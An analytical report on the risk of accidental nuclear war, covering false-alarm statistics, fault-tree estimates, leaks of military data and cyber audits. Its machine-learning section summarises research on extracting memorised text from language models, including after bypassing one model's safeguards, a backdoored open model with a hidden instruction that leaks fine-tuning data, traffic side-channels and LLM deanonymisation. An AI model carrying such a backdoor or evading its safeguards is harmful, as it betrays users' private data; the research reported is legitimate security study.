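| 1 in 10,000, as in a severe crisis | 46% | 99.9% | 46% |

If the chance of an attack is one in a million per hour, or a little under 1 percent a year, a warning from a single sensor is almost certainly false. If there is independent confirmation, the warning is probably real. But if a corrupted processor creates the false warning and feeds both displays, the second display repeats the error and adds no information.

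Even a rare shared fault can cause most of this drop in reliability. If one false warning in a hundred came from the processor and the rest from the first sensor alone, a confirmed warning in the top row would be real about 44 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. Dual phenomenology therefore works only where the two sensors' data travel separately. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, made a similar point in 1987, according to notes in *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018).

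The bottom row shows why a crisis is dangerous even if the equipment works as well as usual. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so one false sensor report could be enough. In the example, NORAD would then have high confidence in a warning that was more likely false than real.

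### Missed attacks and false warnings

Warning software reports a signal when it looks enough like a missile to pass a set threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false warnings. Suppose the software gives every track a score, and the scores of missiles and of clutter follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are five standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 99 percent of missiles then lets through about 0.4 percent of the clutter. A threshold that catches 99.9 percent lets through 2.8 percent, about seven times as many false tracks. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

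The right threshold also depends on the action that the warning would trigger. Weak evidence may justify starting a bomber's engines, but a mistaken launch would be catastrophic, so the threshold for launching should be far higher. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) analyses the choice between alerting a leader now and waiting for more signals. Waiting usually improves the evidence but leaves less time to act.

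Better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error at once, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists this among the possible benefits of AI. It also warns that there is little real-world data on nuclear war with which to train such systems. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 attacks without a miss. They can use missile tests, but a test missile usually flies alone towards empty ocean. They can also simulate enough attacks, but the reliability of the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

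### Estimates from NORAD's conferences

In the 1980s several researchers used NORAD's conference counts to estimate the chance of an accidental war. They defined launch on warning more narrowly than most writers do, as a launch based on data from only one kind of sensor. If the rules required data from two kinds, they called it "launch under attack".

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared launch on warning with launch under attack. She counted six threat assessment conferences, or about one serious false alarm a year. With launch on warning, any of these alarms could in principle start a war if it lasted long enough to persuade the President. With launch under attack, a second false alarm would have to begin within about 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlapped for the three minutes needed to launch.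 If alarms arrive independently at one a year, the chance that the next one comes that soon is 27 in 525,600, the number of minutes in a year. Marsh concluded that this would happen less than once in 19,467 years.

The estimate of 19,467 years depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors in the two sensor reports are independent. At least two of Marsh's six alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in NORAD's own computers and communication equipment. If one alarm in a hundred put false data into both reports, the expected wait would fall to about 100 years, though the President would still have to decide to launch.

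Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from warning to launch and found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. They argued that both superpowers expected to do so in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack had about a 50 percent chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. They did not estimate how often such crises occur, so this figure is not an annual risk of war.

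In this type of model, an alarm is dangerous if officers can't explain it before the time for a decision runs out. The inputs are the number of alarms, the average time to resolve one and the time available. The table shows how much the estimate varies. It assumes a 30-day crisis, one country and resolution times that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 3.5 minutes. The two alarm rates are NORAD's counts of possible threats in 1979 and 1983.

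| Time available | At 78 alarms a year | At 255 alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 78% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 31% | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 2% | 7% |

These are illustrative chances of at least one unresolved alarm, and they count every missile display conference about a possible threat as an alarm. Marsh objected to this in an earlier version of the model by Sennott and Crissey. NORAD did not regard these conferences as false alarms, and their number had risen partly because the sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for convening them. Marsh also objected that the model made retaliation automatic once time ran out.

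The trend can rise or fall depending on which type of conference is counted. Conferences on possible threats rose from 149 in 1980 to 255 in 1983, while threat assessment conferences fell from two to none.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

The most detailed public model is in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They define an inadvertent war as one that begins when leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they think is a counterattack. The model covers only the United States and Russia.

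The model is a fault tree, an engineering diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a large one. Where any one of several events is enough to cause a failure, the model adds their yearly rates. Where several conditions must hold together, it multiplies the rate by the chance of each condition. The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a constant average rate, so if the resulting rate of mistaken launches is x per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

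In calm periods a serious alarm must reach the leaders, and they must then decide to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach them. A separate branch covers a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other country, but it adds little to the total. Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range:

| Input | Range | Basis |
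|---|---|---|
| Lesser alarms, per country | 43 to 255 a year | Counted at NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Serious alarms, per country | 0 or 2 a year | Counted at NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 | Judged from one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Time to decide | 0 to about 25 minutes | Earlier modellers' estimates |
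| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false warning in calm times | 0 to 1, averaging one in three | A statistical rule and one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 1, all values equally likely | No cases |

The average estimate of the chance of an inadvertent war was 2 percent a year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 percent a year. Over 50 years, the chance of war would be about 1 percent at the low end of that range and about 97 percent at the high end.

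Barrett and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which no leader would launch on a false warning in calm times. The average risk fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent. About half of the average risk in the main version therefore comes from calm periods. Crises are more dangerous while they last, but they are so rare in the model that most false alarms occur in calm periods.

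The calm-period risk can be roughly calculated from average values. The two countries together have about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or some 63 over the model's 37 years. The model assumes that none of these led to a full missile attack conference. Under its statistical rule, an event that has never happened in n trials has an average chance of 1 in n + 2, here about 1 in 65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the one-in-three chance that a conference leads to a launch gives about 0.9 percent a year. Only the alarm rate was counted directly, and only in the United States. The one-in-three figure mostly reflects a starting assumption that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If the chance of a launch after a conference were 1 in 100 instead, the result would be about 0.03 percent a year.

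If there had been half as many false alarms, there would also have been half as many examples of officers handling them safely, so the same rule would give each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the President. In the simplified calculation, the two effects almost cancel out. Barrett and colleagues note that the higher chance per alarm also offsets reductions in false alarms in the full model. Halving false alarms in practice should therefore reduce the risk by more than the model implies.

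### Leaving out cyberattacks and AI

No published estimate appears to include cyberattacks or machine learning in a model of this kind. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, warns that hackers could insert a false warning and make it look like the work of an innocent country, but it gives no probability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists ways AI could fail in NC3, including made-up output, automation bias and poisoned training data, also without giving probabilities.

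Attackers are hard to include in these estimates because they can choose when to act. If a crisis has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year and lasts about three weeks, a random false alarm has roughly a one in 850 chance of falling during one. An attacker who already has access can wait for a crisis. An attacker might also corrupt both sensor reports at once, which the estimates treat as extremely unlikely because they assume the reports fail independently.

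AI could raise some of the inputs to these estimates and lower others. Better filtering might reduce false alarms and leave more time to decide, but leaders who trusted the software more might be more willing to launch on its warnings. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, it could become a new source of error common to both. Some of these effects can be measured. The Federation's memo proposes testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which could show how often people accept a false warning.

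### Can the estimates be trusted?

False alarms are not independent of each other. The same fault at NORAD produced false reports of missiles on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, much closer together than would be expected at a constant rate. A crisis also changes how officers interpret an alarm. According to Blair, NORAD worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues account for some of this by using looser rules for crises, but they otherwise model sensors and alarm rates as they are in calm times.

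The data are also more than forty years old. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, and the United States and Russia have since replaced much of their equipment. Because Russian data are lacking, the model assumes that Russia's warning system works much like the American one and has similar alarm rates.

The absence of a nuclear war so far is consistent with nearly all the published estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent launch would justify rejecting, at 95 percent confidence, an annual risk above 8 percent. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 percent.

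Other authors have arrived at similar figures. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how analysts can study the steps that could lead to a catastrophe to estimate its risk, even if it has never happened. He had earlier estimated the risk of a US-Russian nuclear war from any cause at about 1 percent a year. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* put the chance of nuclear war over a 66-year period at more than 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. This agreement only weakly supports the figures, since the estimates cover different causes of war and rely on much of the same short history. Barrett and colleagues also took their crisis rate from Hellman.

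*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls probabilities based on so little evidence "fuzzy". A government could reasonably spend money to reduce a risk estimated at 1 percent a year, but it would be a mistake to treat that estimate as a measurement.

### Using the models to compare options

The models are more useful for comparing changes to a warning system, because many of the doubtful inputs are the same before and after the change. Barrett and colleagues estimated what would happen if missile submarines stayed far enough from the other country's coast to give its leaders more time. The median annual risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 percent if one country did this and to 0.3 percent if both did. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time reduced the risk to 0.5 percent. The ranking of these measures could change if, for example, submarines were a less important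 source of false alarms than they assumed.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar view in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). They doubted that an overall estimate of the risk of nuclear war would help policymakers much, but thought risk analysis could help with narrower questions and with comparing options. Their 2024 sequel recommends using conditional probabilities for events that depend on one another. In a warning model, an analyst would estimate how likely the radar is to give a false report when the satellite already has, instead of multiplying the two sensors' separate false-report rates.

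Strategic Command already estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), a study of an American testing instruction. That figure concerns the "always" half of the always/never standard. For the "never" half, it would be equally useful to measure how often a single fault puts the same false data on several command posts' screens.

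## Leaks of sensitive data and what an adversary can infer from them

The published estimates of the risk of accidental war don't account for an adversary who has learned where a country's weapons are, or how its warning system distinguishes real missiles from false ones. An adversary can learn this from data leaked through careless handling, insiders or exposed databases, or infer it from records that look harmless individually. Most of the documented cases are American or French, probably because journalists and auditors in those countries can look for leaks and publish what they find.

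### Careless handling

Between 2013 and 2021, American troops who guarded nuclear bombs in Europe made digital flashcards to memorise their duties and left them on public study websites. According to NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*, the cards included the exact locations of weapons, camera positions, patrol patterns, and the duress words guards use to signal that they are being threatened. Foeke Postma of the investigative group Bellingcat found cards from all six European bases that reportedly store the bombs, according to AFP. Some cards showed which shelters had "hot" vaults, meaning vaults with live weapons.

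Vice's *US Military Personnel Spilled Nuclear Secrets in Online Flashcards* describes how Postma found the publicly accessible cards by searching Google for the names of air bases together with terms such as "vault". The cards disappeared after Bellingcat contacted the military. They would have been more useful to a thief or saboteur than to a government planning a nuclear attack, because such an attack would target the whole base.

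On 15 March 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent details of upcoming air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had invited by mistake. According to the DoD Inspector General (2025), Hegseth gave the number of piloted aircraft and their strike times two to four hours before they struck. Some of this information matched an email that Central Command had classified as secret.

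Hegseth replied that he had the authority to declassify the information. The inspector general agreed, but found that he had broken a rule against sending such information from a personal phone over an unapproved app. JNS's *Hegseth risked operational security in Yemen strikes, Pentagon report finds* quotes the inspector general's finding that Houthi forces might have moved people and equipment out of the way if they had seen the messages. There is no public sign that they saw them, and The Atlantic published nothing until nine days after the strikes.

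Signal encrypts messages, but the editor was a member of the chat and could read them. Hegseth also had a secure alternative, because an aide whose job is to provide him with classified communications was with him just before and during the strikes. In a nuclear crisis, the formal conferences would run over secure lines, but leaders might still discuss the crisis on their own phones.

Nuclear weapons laboratories and factories have had trouble with unsuitable or poorly protected computers. In September 2025 the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) opened a case about classified information on unapproved systems at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026) concerns a classified desktop computer at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American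 nuclear weapons. Its *Security Enforcement Documents* list an earlier incident involving Sandia National Laboratories that was similar to the one in Santa Barbara. A notice of investigation is not a finding of fault, and no public evidence shows that any of these incidents gave weapon data to a foreign state.

### Insiders

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a job that gave him access to intelligence he had no need to read. From 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023, he posted classified documents on Discord, a chat service. Supervisors had warned him in September and October 2022 about his interest in intelligence material, but he kept his access. In November 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

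Most of the leaked documents concerned the war in Ukraine. One, which The Washington Post reported on in 2023, described a Chinese hypersonic missile test that February and included an assessment that the missile would probably get through American defences. China therefore learned what worried American analysts and how closely American sensors had followed the test. Some of the Ukraine documents later circulated with altered casualty figures, so a real leak can also make a forgery more believable.

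In another case, David Slater, a retired Army officer, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command in early 2022 and attended secret briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. According to the Justice Department, he passed some of the information to a person on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine and asked him what was on the screens at work. He pleaded guilty in July 2025. Nothing in the public record suggests that he disclosed nuclear plans.

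### Exposed databases

The Defense Manpower Data Center keeps the Pentagon's main personnel records, more than 60 million of them. Between October 2025 and July 2026, a small number of unauthorised users gained access to files on 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, a defence official told ABC News (*Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people*, 2026). *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the files were unencrypted and that the users got in through a flaw in a file-sharing system that nobody noticed for nine months. Officials say they have found no misuse so far.

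YAC News' *FBI and Pentagon Staff Records Exposed in Breaches Disclosed Days Apart* (2026), from a small online outlet, describes the letter the Pentagon sent to those affected 64 days after it found the flaw. Each record held a Social Security number and at least one other item, such as a birth date, contact details or a code for the person's military job. The job codes matter most for nuclear command because the Air Force gives its nuclear and missile operations officers the code 13N. If the files included Air Force codes, a thief could pick these officers out of millions of records with one search.

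Medical records are another weak point. In 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was still failing to protect the electronic health records of top officials (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon still failing to secure health records of top officials, audit finds*). That failure is less serious than a known theft of the records would be.

### Putting harmless records together

An adversary can also infer secrets from public data. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), an audit of the Pentagon's handling of such data, describes how someone can combine traces from phones, websites, ships and aircraft into a detailed profile. GAO's investigators used an identifier in a military press release about a service member who had completed sniper training to find the person's date of birth and photographs of relatives. They also found live tracking data for an aircraft carrier, as well as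 online groups where sailors' families shared news of port visits.

Nine of the ten military organisations that GAO examined did not train staff consistently on these risks. Eight had not assessed the threat across all the required areas of security.

The French submarine base at Île Longue, near Brest, is the best-documented nuclear example. The country's four ballistic-missile submarines are based there, and more than 2,000 people work at the site. Workers pass through facial scanners and hand in their phones, but the guards overlooked smartwatches, which recorded runs inside the base and uploaded them to Strava, a fitness app, after their owners left. The newspaper Le Monde published these findings in January 2025, and *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) summarises them. More than 450 Strava users had been active at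 the base over ten years, many under their real names, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France* (2025).

The gaps between runs revealed the most, because sailors on patrol do not upload workouts. Three men stopped uploading on 3 February 2023 and resumed on 25 March, and NDTV's *Strava Fitness App Leads to Massive Security Breach on French Nuclear Submarines* concludes that they had been on patrol together. The gap was 50 days, but one of the men later wrote of more than two and a half months on board, so the gap may be only a rough guide to the length of the patrol.

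Several quiet accounts are much stronger evidence of a departure than one, provided the sailors post independently. Suppose a sailor ashore posts three runs a week on average, at random times. The chance that he posts nothing for a week is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. For three such sailors acting independently, the chance that none of them posts is about 1 in 8,000. But a shared holiday or a new order against smartwatches would stop all three from posting without any submarine leaving port. Ignoring such shared causes is the same mistake as treating two warning displays fed by one processor as independent.

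Gosselin, a member of the French parliament, asked the armed forces ministry in a written question, *Strava*, what it was doing about the leak. The ministry replied in March 2025 that submarines leave Brest on the surface, under protection, for trials and training as well as patrols. It said that the data in the press could at most date a movement afterwards, without revealing its purpose or route. The ministry is right about the route, but an observer might work out that a submarine had left while it was still at sea, because sailors' accounts go quiet within days and a patrol lasts about ten weeks.

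A local newspaper, Le Télégramme, had reported on Strava use at the same base in 2018. Publicity alone evidently did not solve the problem, because in March 2026 Le Monde's *'StravaLeaks'* (2026) used a sailor's workout to locate the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle in real time as it approached the Middle East. The carrier can launch nuclear-armed aircraft.

The cases also differ in how much the owner of the data could do after discovering the leak:

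| Case | Time exposed | What the owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| Flashcards | Up to eight years | Passwords and duress words, but not the position of the vaults |
| Discord documents | More than a year | Access rules, but not what readers had already learned |
| Signal chat | Two to four hours before the strikes | The strike times, if anyone had noticed |
| Pentagon personnel files | Nine months | Some contact details, but not birth dates or past jobs |
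| Submarine crews' workouts | About ten years | The rules on watches, but not the record of past patrols |

### What machine learning adds

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model may reproduce it exactly when a user supplies the opening words. Because of this behaviour, which researchers call memorisation, anyone who can query a model may be able to recover some of its training data.

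Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that anyone can download, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B short extracts from the first Harry Potter novel. For 42 percent of the book, the model had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) without error. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025, which have safeguards against copying. They extracted 77 percent of the same novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced up to 96 percent of a book, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 percent.

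A secret memo might enter a training set only once, whereas copies of a famous novel appear all over the web. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model). If this holds for larger models than the ones they measured, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store the average document.

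The calculation is very different for fine-tuning, in which an organisation trains an existing model further on its own files. If a military fine-tuned the same model on a secret archive of 10 million tokens, the model would have room for almost 3,000 bits per token, and 17 bits are enough to record a token exactly. The model might not memorise the archive, but limited capacity would no longer prevent it from doing so.

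Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a related danger in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They played a dishonest developer who publishes a free model with a hidden instruction, waits for someone else to fine-tune it on 5,000 private examples, and then queries the result. They recovered up to 76 percent of the private queries word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 95 percent in ideal conditions. The attack requires querying the fine-tuned model, which would be difficult for the developer if the model were on an isolated military network. But a spy with an ordinary account on that network could query it, and might recover files he had no permission to open.

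The questions staff put to a chatbot can also reveal secrets. A staff officer who suddenly asks about fuel for missile carriers and road conditions near a base reveals something about the plan, at least to whoever runs the service. An eavesdropper may also be able to infer the topic without reading the question, because chatbots send their answers in small encrypted pieces whose sizes and timing depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained software to recognise conversations on a chosen topic from this pattern alone. They tested 28 models, with one conversation on the topic for every 10,000 on other subjects. For many of the models, the software found 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false matches. Several companies have since added random padding to their traffic.

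Some officials also paste documents into commercial tools. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of the American civilian cybersecurity agency had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The uploads set off automatic security warnings. The documents were for official use only but not classified. The company now has a copy of the text on its computers, whether or not it trains its models on it.

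The largest change may be that combining records now takes less work. Le Monde's journalists had to match sailors' accounts to names and dates by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could match anonymous online profiles to other profiles of the same people. With the system set so that 90 percent of the proposed matches were right, the models found up to 68 percent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. The people identified were ordinary internet users who wrote a good deal about themselves. Careful officers would be harder to identify, but an adversary looking for a submarine crew needs to identify only its careless members.

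### Finding the weapons

A leak can destabilize a crisis most directly by revealing where a country's retaliatory forces are. Mobile missiles and submarines survive because an attacker can't find them. If a government suspects that its rival can find its forces, it has more reason to launch on warning, disperse them or give local commanders authority to fire.

A leaked position loses value quickly if the weapon can move. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. The number of warheads needed to cover everywhere it could have gone is roughly (30t/5)², where t is the number of hours since the sighting:

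| Hours since the sighting | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 144 |

These figures are invented, and real launchers may have to stay on a few roads. But the figures show why a single old photograph is a minor problem, while a steady feed of positions, such as from a phone in the driver's pocket, could put the whole force at risk. A submarine is even harder to find. Ten days after leaving port at 5 knots, it could be anywhere within 2,200 kilometres. An enemy might use the Île Longue workouts to choose when to wait outside Brest, but they would not help it find a submarine already out in the Atlantic.

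One of the most damaging American leaks of the Cold War may have made the Soviet deterrent more secure. From the late 1960s until 1985, the US Navy communications specialist John Walker and the people he recruited sold the Soviet Union the keys to naval cipher machines. Soviet officers could read American messages, and they learned how well the US Navy was tracking their submarines. Many historians think this contributed to the Soviet decisions to build quieter submarines and keep those with long-range missiles in protected waters close to home. The leak thus removed a hidden American advantage of the kind that Gartzke and Lindsay consider dangerous. In a war, however, reading American naval messages could have given the Soviet Union a large advantage of its own.

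### Exposed warning thresholds

An attacker who learns the threshold of a country's warning software knows how much to disguise a missile. In the earlier bell-curve example, the threshold catches 99 percent of missiles. If an attacker can lower a missile's score by one standard deviation, perhaps by changing how the engine burns, detection falls to 91 percent. If the score drops by two standard deviations, detection falls to 63 percent.

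The same knowledge helps someone who wants to cause a false alarm. Ordinary clutter passes the threshold about 0.4 percent of the time, but a decoy that scores two standard deviations higher would pass 25 percent of the time. An attacker who did not know the threshold could try the same tricks, but would have to guess how well they worked, and a failed attempt might expose the plan. Dual phenomenology limits the damage, since deceiving an infrared satellite does not deceive a radar.

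No documented leak has included the thresholds of a nuclear warning system. The Discord document on the Chinese missile test is the most similar case, because it gave China evidence of what American sensors could observe.

### Pressure on people

An adversary can use personal data to reach the people who operate the system. GAO reports that researchers at Duke University bought data on American service members from commercial brokers for as little as 12.5 cents a person. An American rule from January 2025 restricts bulk sales to certain hostile countries, but officials told GAO that it does not restrict sales to other foreign buyers. Pentagon officials also said that they had seen people target the families of deployed troops. GAO describes hypothetical scenarios in which someone threatens or abducts a relative to extract military information.

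The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons for debts, heavy drinking and mental illness, among other things, partly because these could make them vulnerable to pressure. Leaked medical or financial records would let a foreign intelligence service run a similar check to find people it could pressure. YAC News reports that hackers linked to Iran have threatened American troops in the Gulf and posted a list that supposedly gives the names and telephone numbers of 2,379 Marines. No public evidence connects this to the breach of the Pentagon's personnel records.

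In July 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, while he was running in Krasnodar. Rzhitsky had posted his regular routes on Strava, and the5krunner's *Strava* (2026), a blog post on the app's security problems, attributes the killing to those posts. The killer may have used the app, but published accounts do not establish that he needed it.

Blackmailing one officer would not produce a launch, because American crews need a valid order and a second person's agreement. A blackmailed officer could more easily disclose procedures or patrol dates, or sabotage equipment. In a crisis, a more plausible danger is that threats to families would distract a warning crew or keep some of its members at home.

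### When openness steadies a rival

Some disclosure makes nuclear war less likely. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged data on the numbers and bases of their long-range weapons and allowed inspections, which gave each side less reason to fear a hidden build-up. Neither had to reveal where its submarines were on patrol. A leak showing the size of an arsenal could likewise reassure a rival that had feared a larger one, but a leak of the weapons' current positions could not reassure the country that owns them.

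Even accurate figures on nuclear forces can unsettle the weaker side. In October 1961 the American government announced that its nuclear forces far outmatched the Soviet Union's, after satellite photographs had disproved fears of a Soviet lead in missiles. Historians often list the exposure of Soviet weakness among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the following year.

Leaked secrets have also helped governments understand an opponent's fears. Oleg Gordievsky passed Britain the KGB's orders to watch for a Western nuclear attack, and the warnings that reached Washington may have persuaded some American officials that the Soviet leadership was truly afraid.

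No public case shows that a leak changed a decision about whether to use nuclear weapons. The closest example is from the Cuban missile crisis. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, had given the United States and Britain manuals for Soviet missiles, and CIA analysts used them in October 1962 to estimate how soon the missiles in Cuba could fire. Historians disagree about how much this affected President Kennedy's choices, since spy planes had already photographed the launch sites. Governments seldom disclose what they learn from stolen secrets, so other leaks could have influenced decisions without the public knowing.

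## Security audits and known intrusions

Auditors and test teams look for weaknesses in military networks, and officials and reporters have disclosed some intrusions. No public evidence shows that an outsider has ever broken into the systems that warn the United States of a nuclear attack or carry launch orders. But most audits of those systems are secret, and neither intruders nor their victims have much reason to publicise a breach.

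### Warnings from 2013 to 2018

The Defense Science Board examined cyberattacks in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Its task force spent 18 months hearing from officials and specialists but did not test any equipment itself. The report ranks attackers in six tiers. Those at the bottom use weaknesses that others have found, and those in the middle find new ones. The few states at the top can create weaknesses, for instance by tampering with equipment before delivery.

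The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical military computers would work under attack from a top-tier state. The armed forces regularly checked nuclear systems for reliability, but nobody had assessed most of them from end to end against such an attack. In March 2013 General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that he saw no significant weakness in American nuclear command. By the task force's account, nobody had done the work needed to confirm this. When a senator asked whether Russia and China could keep hackers out of their nuclear systems, Kehler said he did not know.

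Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, later proposed that the United States discuss the problem with both countries. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought "uncertainty in the cyber foundations" of nuclear command and attack warning put mutual deterrence at risk.

GAO had more direct evidence in 2018, from the Pentagon's own reports on cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with staff from nine major weapon programmes. The Pentagon was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons, according to the trade publication HSToday. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) notes that testers routinely found "mission-critical" weaknesses in weapons under development. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another test showed that engineers had fixed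 only one of 20 weaknesses found earlier. GAO did not name the systems, so it is unclear whether any belonged to NC3. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic.

In one case, intrusion-detection software detected the test team, but it displayed a red warning all the time, and the operators had learned to ignore it. Harold Brown had feared the same reaction to NORAD's false alarms in 1980.

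### What a test attack can show

Pentagon test teams that imitate an enemy are called red teams. If a red team gets in, a weakness exists and the defenders failed to stop someone from using it that day. The result does not show how likely a foreign government would be to succeed, because red teams often start with help that a real attacker would have to obtain, such as technical documents or an account inside the network, and they face no retaliation if caught.

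Real attackers have advantages over red teams. The tests that GAO reviewed lasted days or weeks, while a state can spend years on one target. Some teams were not allowed to test certain equipment, such as contractors' networks. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) carried out more than 50 cyber assessments in 2018 and found a gap between its red teams and advanced adversaries. In its report for 2022, DOT&E said that shortages of resources and staff still limited its ability to imitate state attackers.

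A failed test attack is harder to interpret. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses and testers have an 80 percent chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent, so they will nearly always leave at least one for an attacker to find. But an attack on nuclear command may have to pass several barriers. If an intruder has even odds at each of five independent barriers, the chance of passing all five is about 3 percent. If one password opens all five and the intruder has even odds of stealing it, the chance is 50 percent. A team that tests one component at a time can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

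Even sound findings may not reach the right people in a form they can use. David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, said in May 2025 that the department published analyses of individual weapons, but he did not think combatant commands such as Strategic Command understood what the findings meant for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### Recent audits

The broadest current review is GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. They include new missile-warning satellites, the replacement for the Minuteman missile and the aircraft that will relay orders to submarines. GAO sent questionnaires to programme offices, read their documents and interviewed officials, but did not test any of the systems by attacking them.

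Only four of 19 programmes on a rapid-development route had completed or planned the recommended cyber assessments before moving to the next stage, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. Both shares are low, though the drop from 25 to 21 percent means little with so few programmes. Fewer large, conventionally managed programmes did their assessments on time than in the previous year. Several programmes planned to test later than the guidance recommended, when weaknesses are harder to fix. The totals do not separate nuclear systems from the rest, but FORGE, the new ground system for the missile-warning satellites, began on the rapid route before moving to one designed for software.

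The main public audit of nuclear weapons themselves is GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022). It examined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American warheads, and the seven contractors that run its sites. GAO compared their documents with six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously.

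| Type of computer | NNSA in 2022 | Contractors in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office and design computers | Four of six practices in full, two in part | Three of six in full |
| Factory equipment and building controls | None in full | NNSA was still writing guidance |
| Computers in or touching a weapon | Most practices, but no strategy for the specific threats | NNSA was still writing guidance |

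Three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee subcontractors' cybersecurity. In May 2023 GAO reported that NNSA had not fully carried out any of GAO's nine recommendations. GAO has since marked all nine as implemented, but the progress has mostly been in rules and plans. For example, GAO had asked NNSA to work out what resources it needed to secure factory equipment, and closed the recommendation after the agency produced a business case, which does not show that the equipment is now secure.

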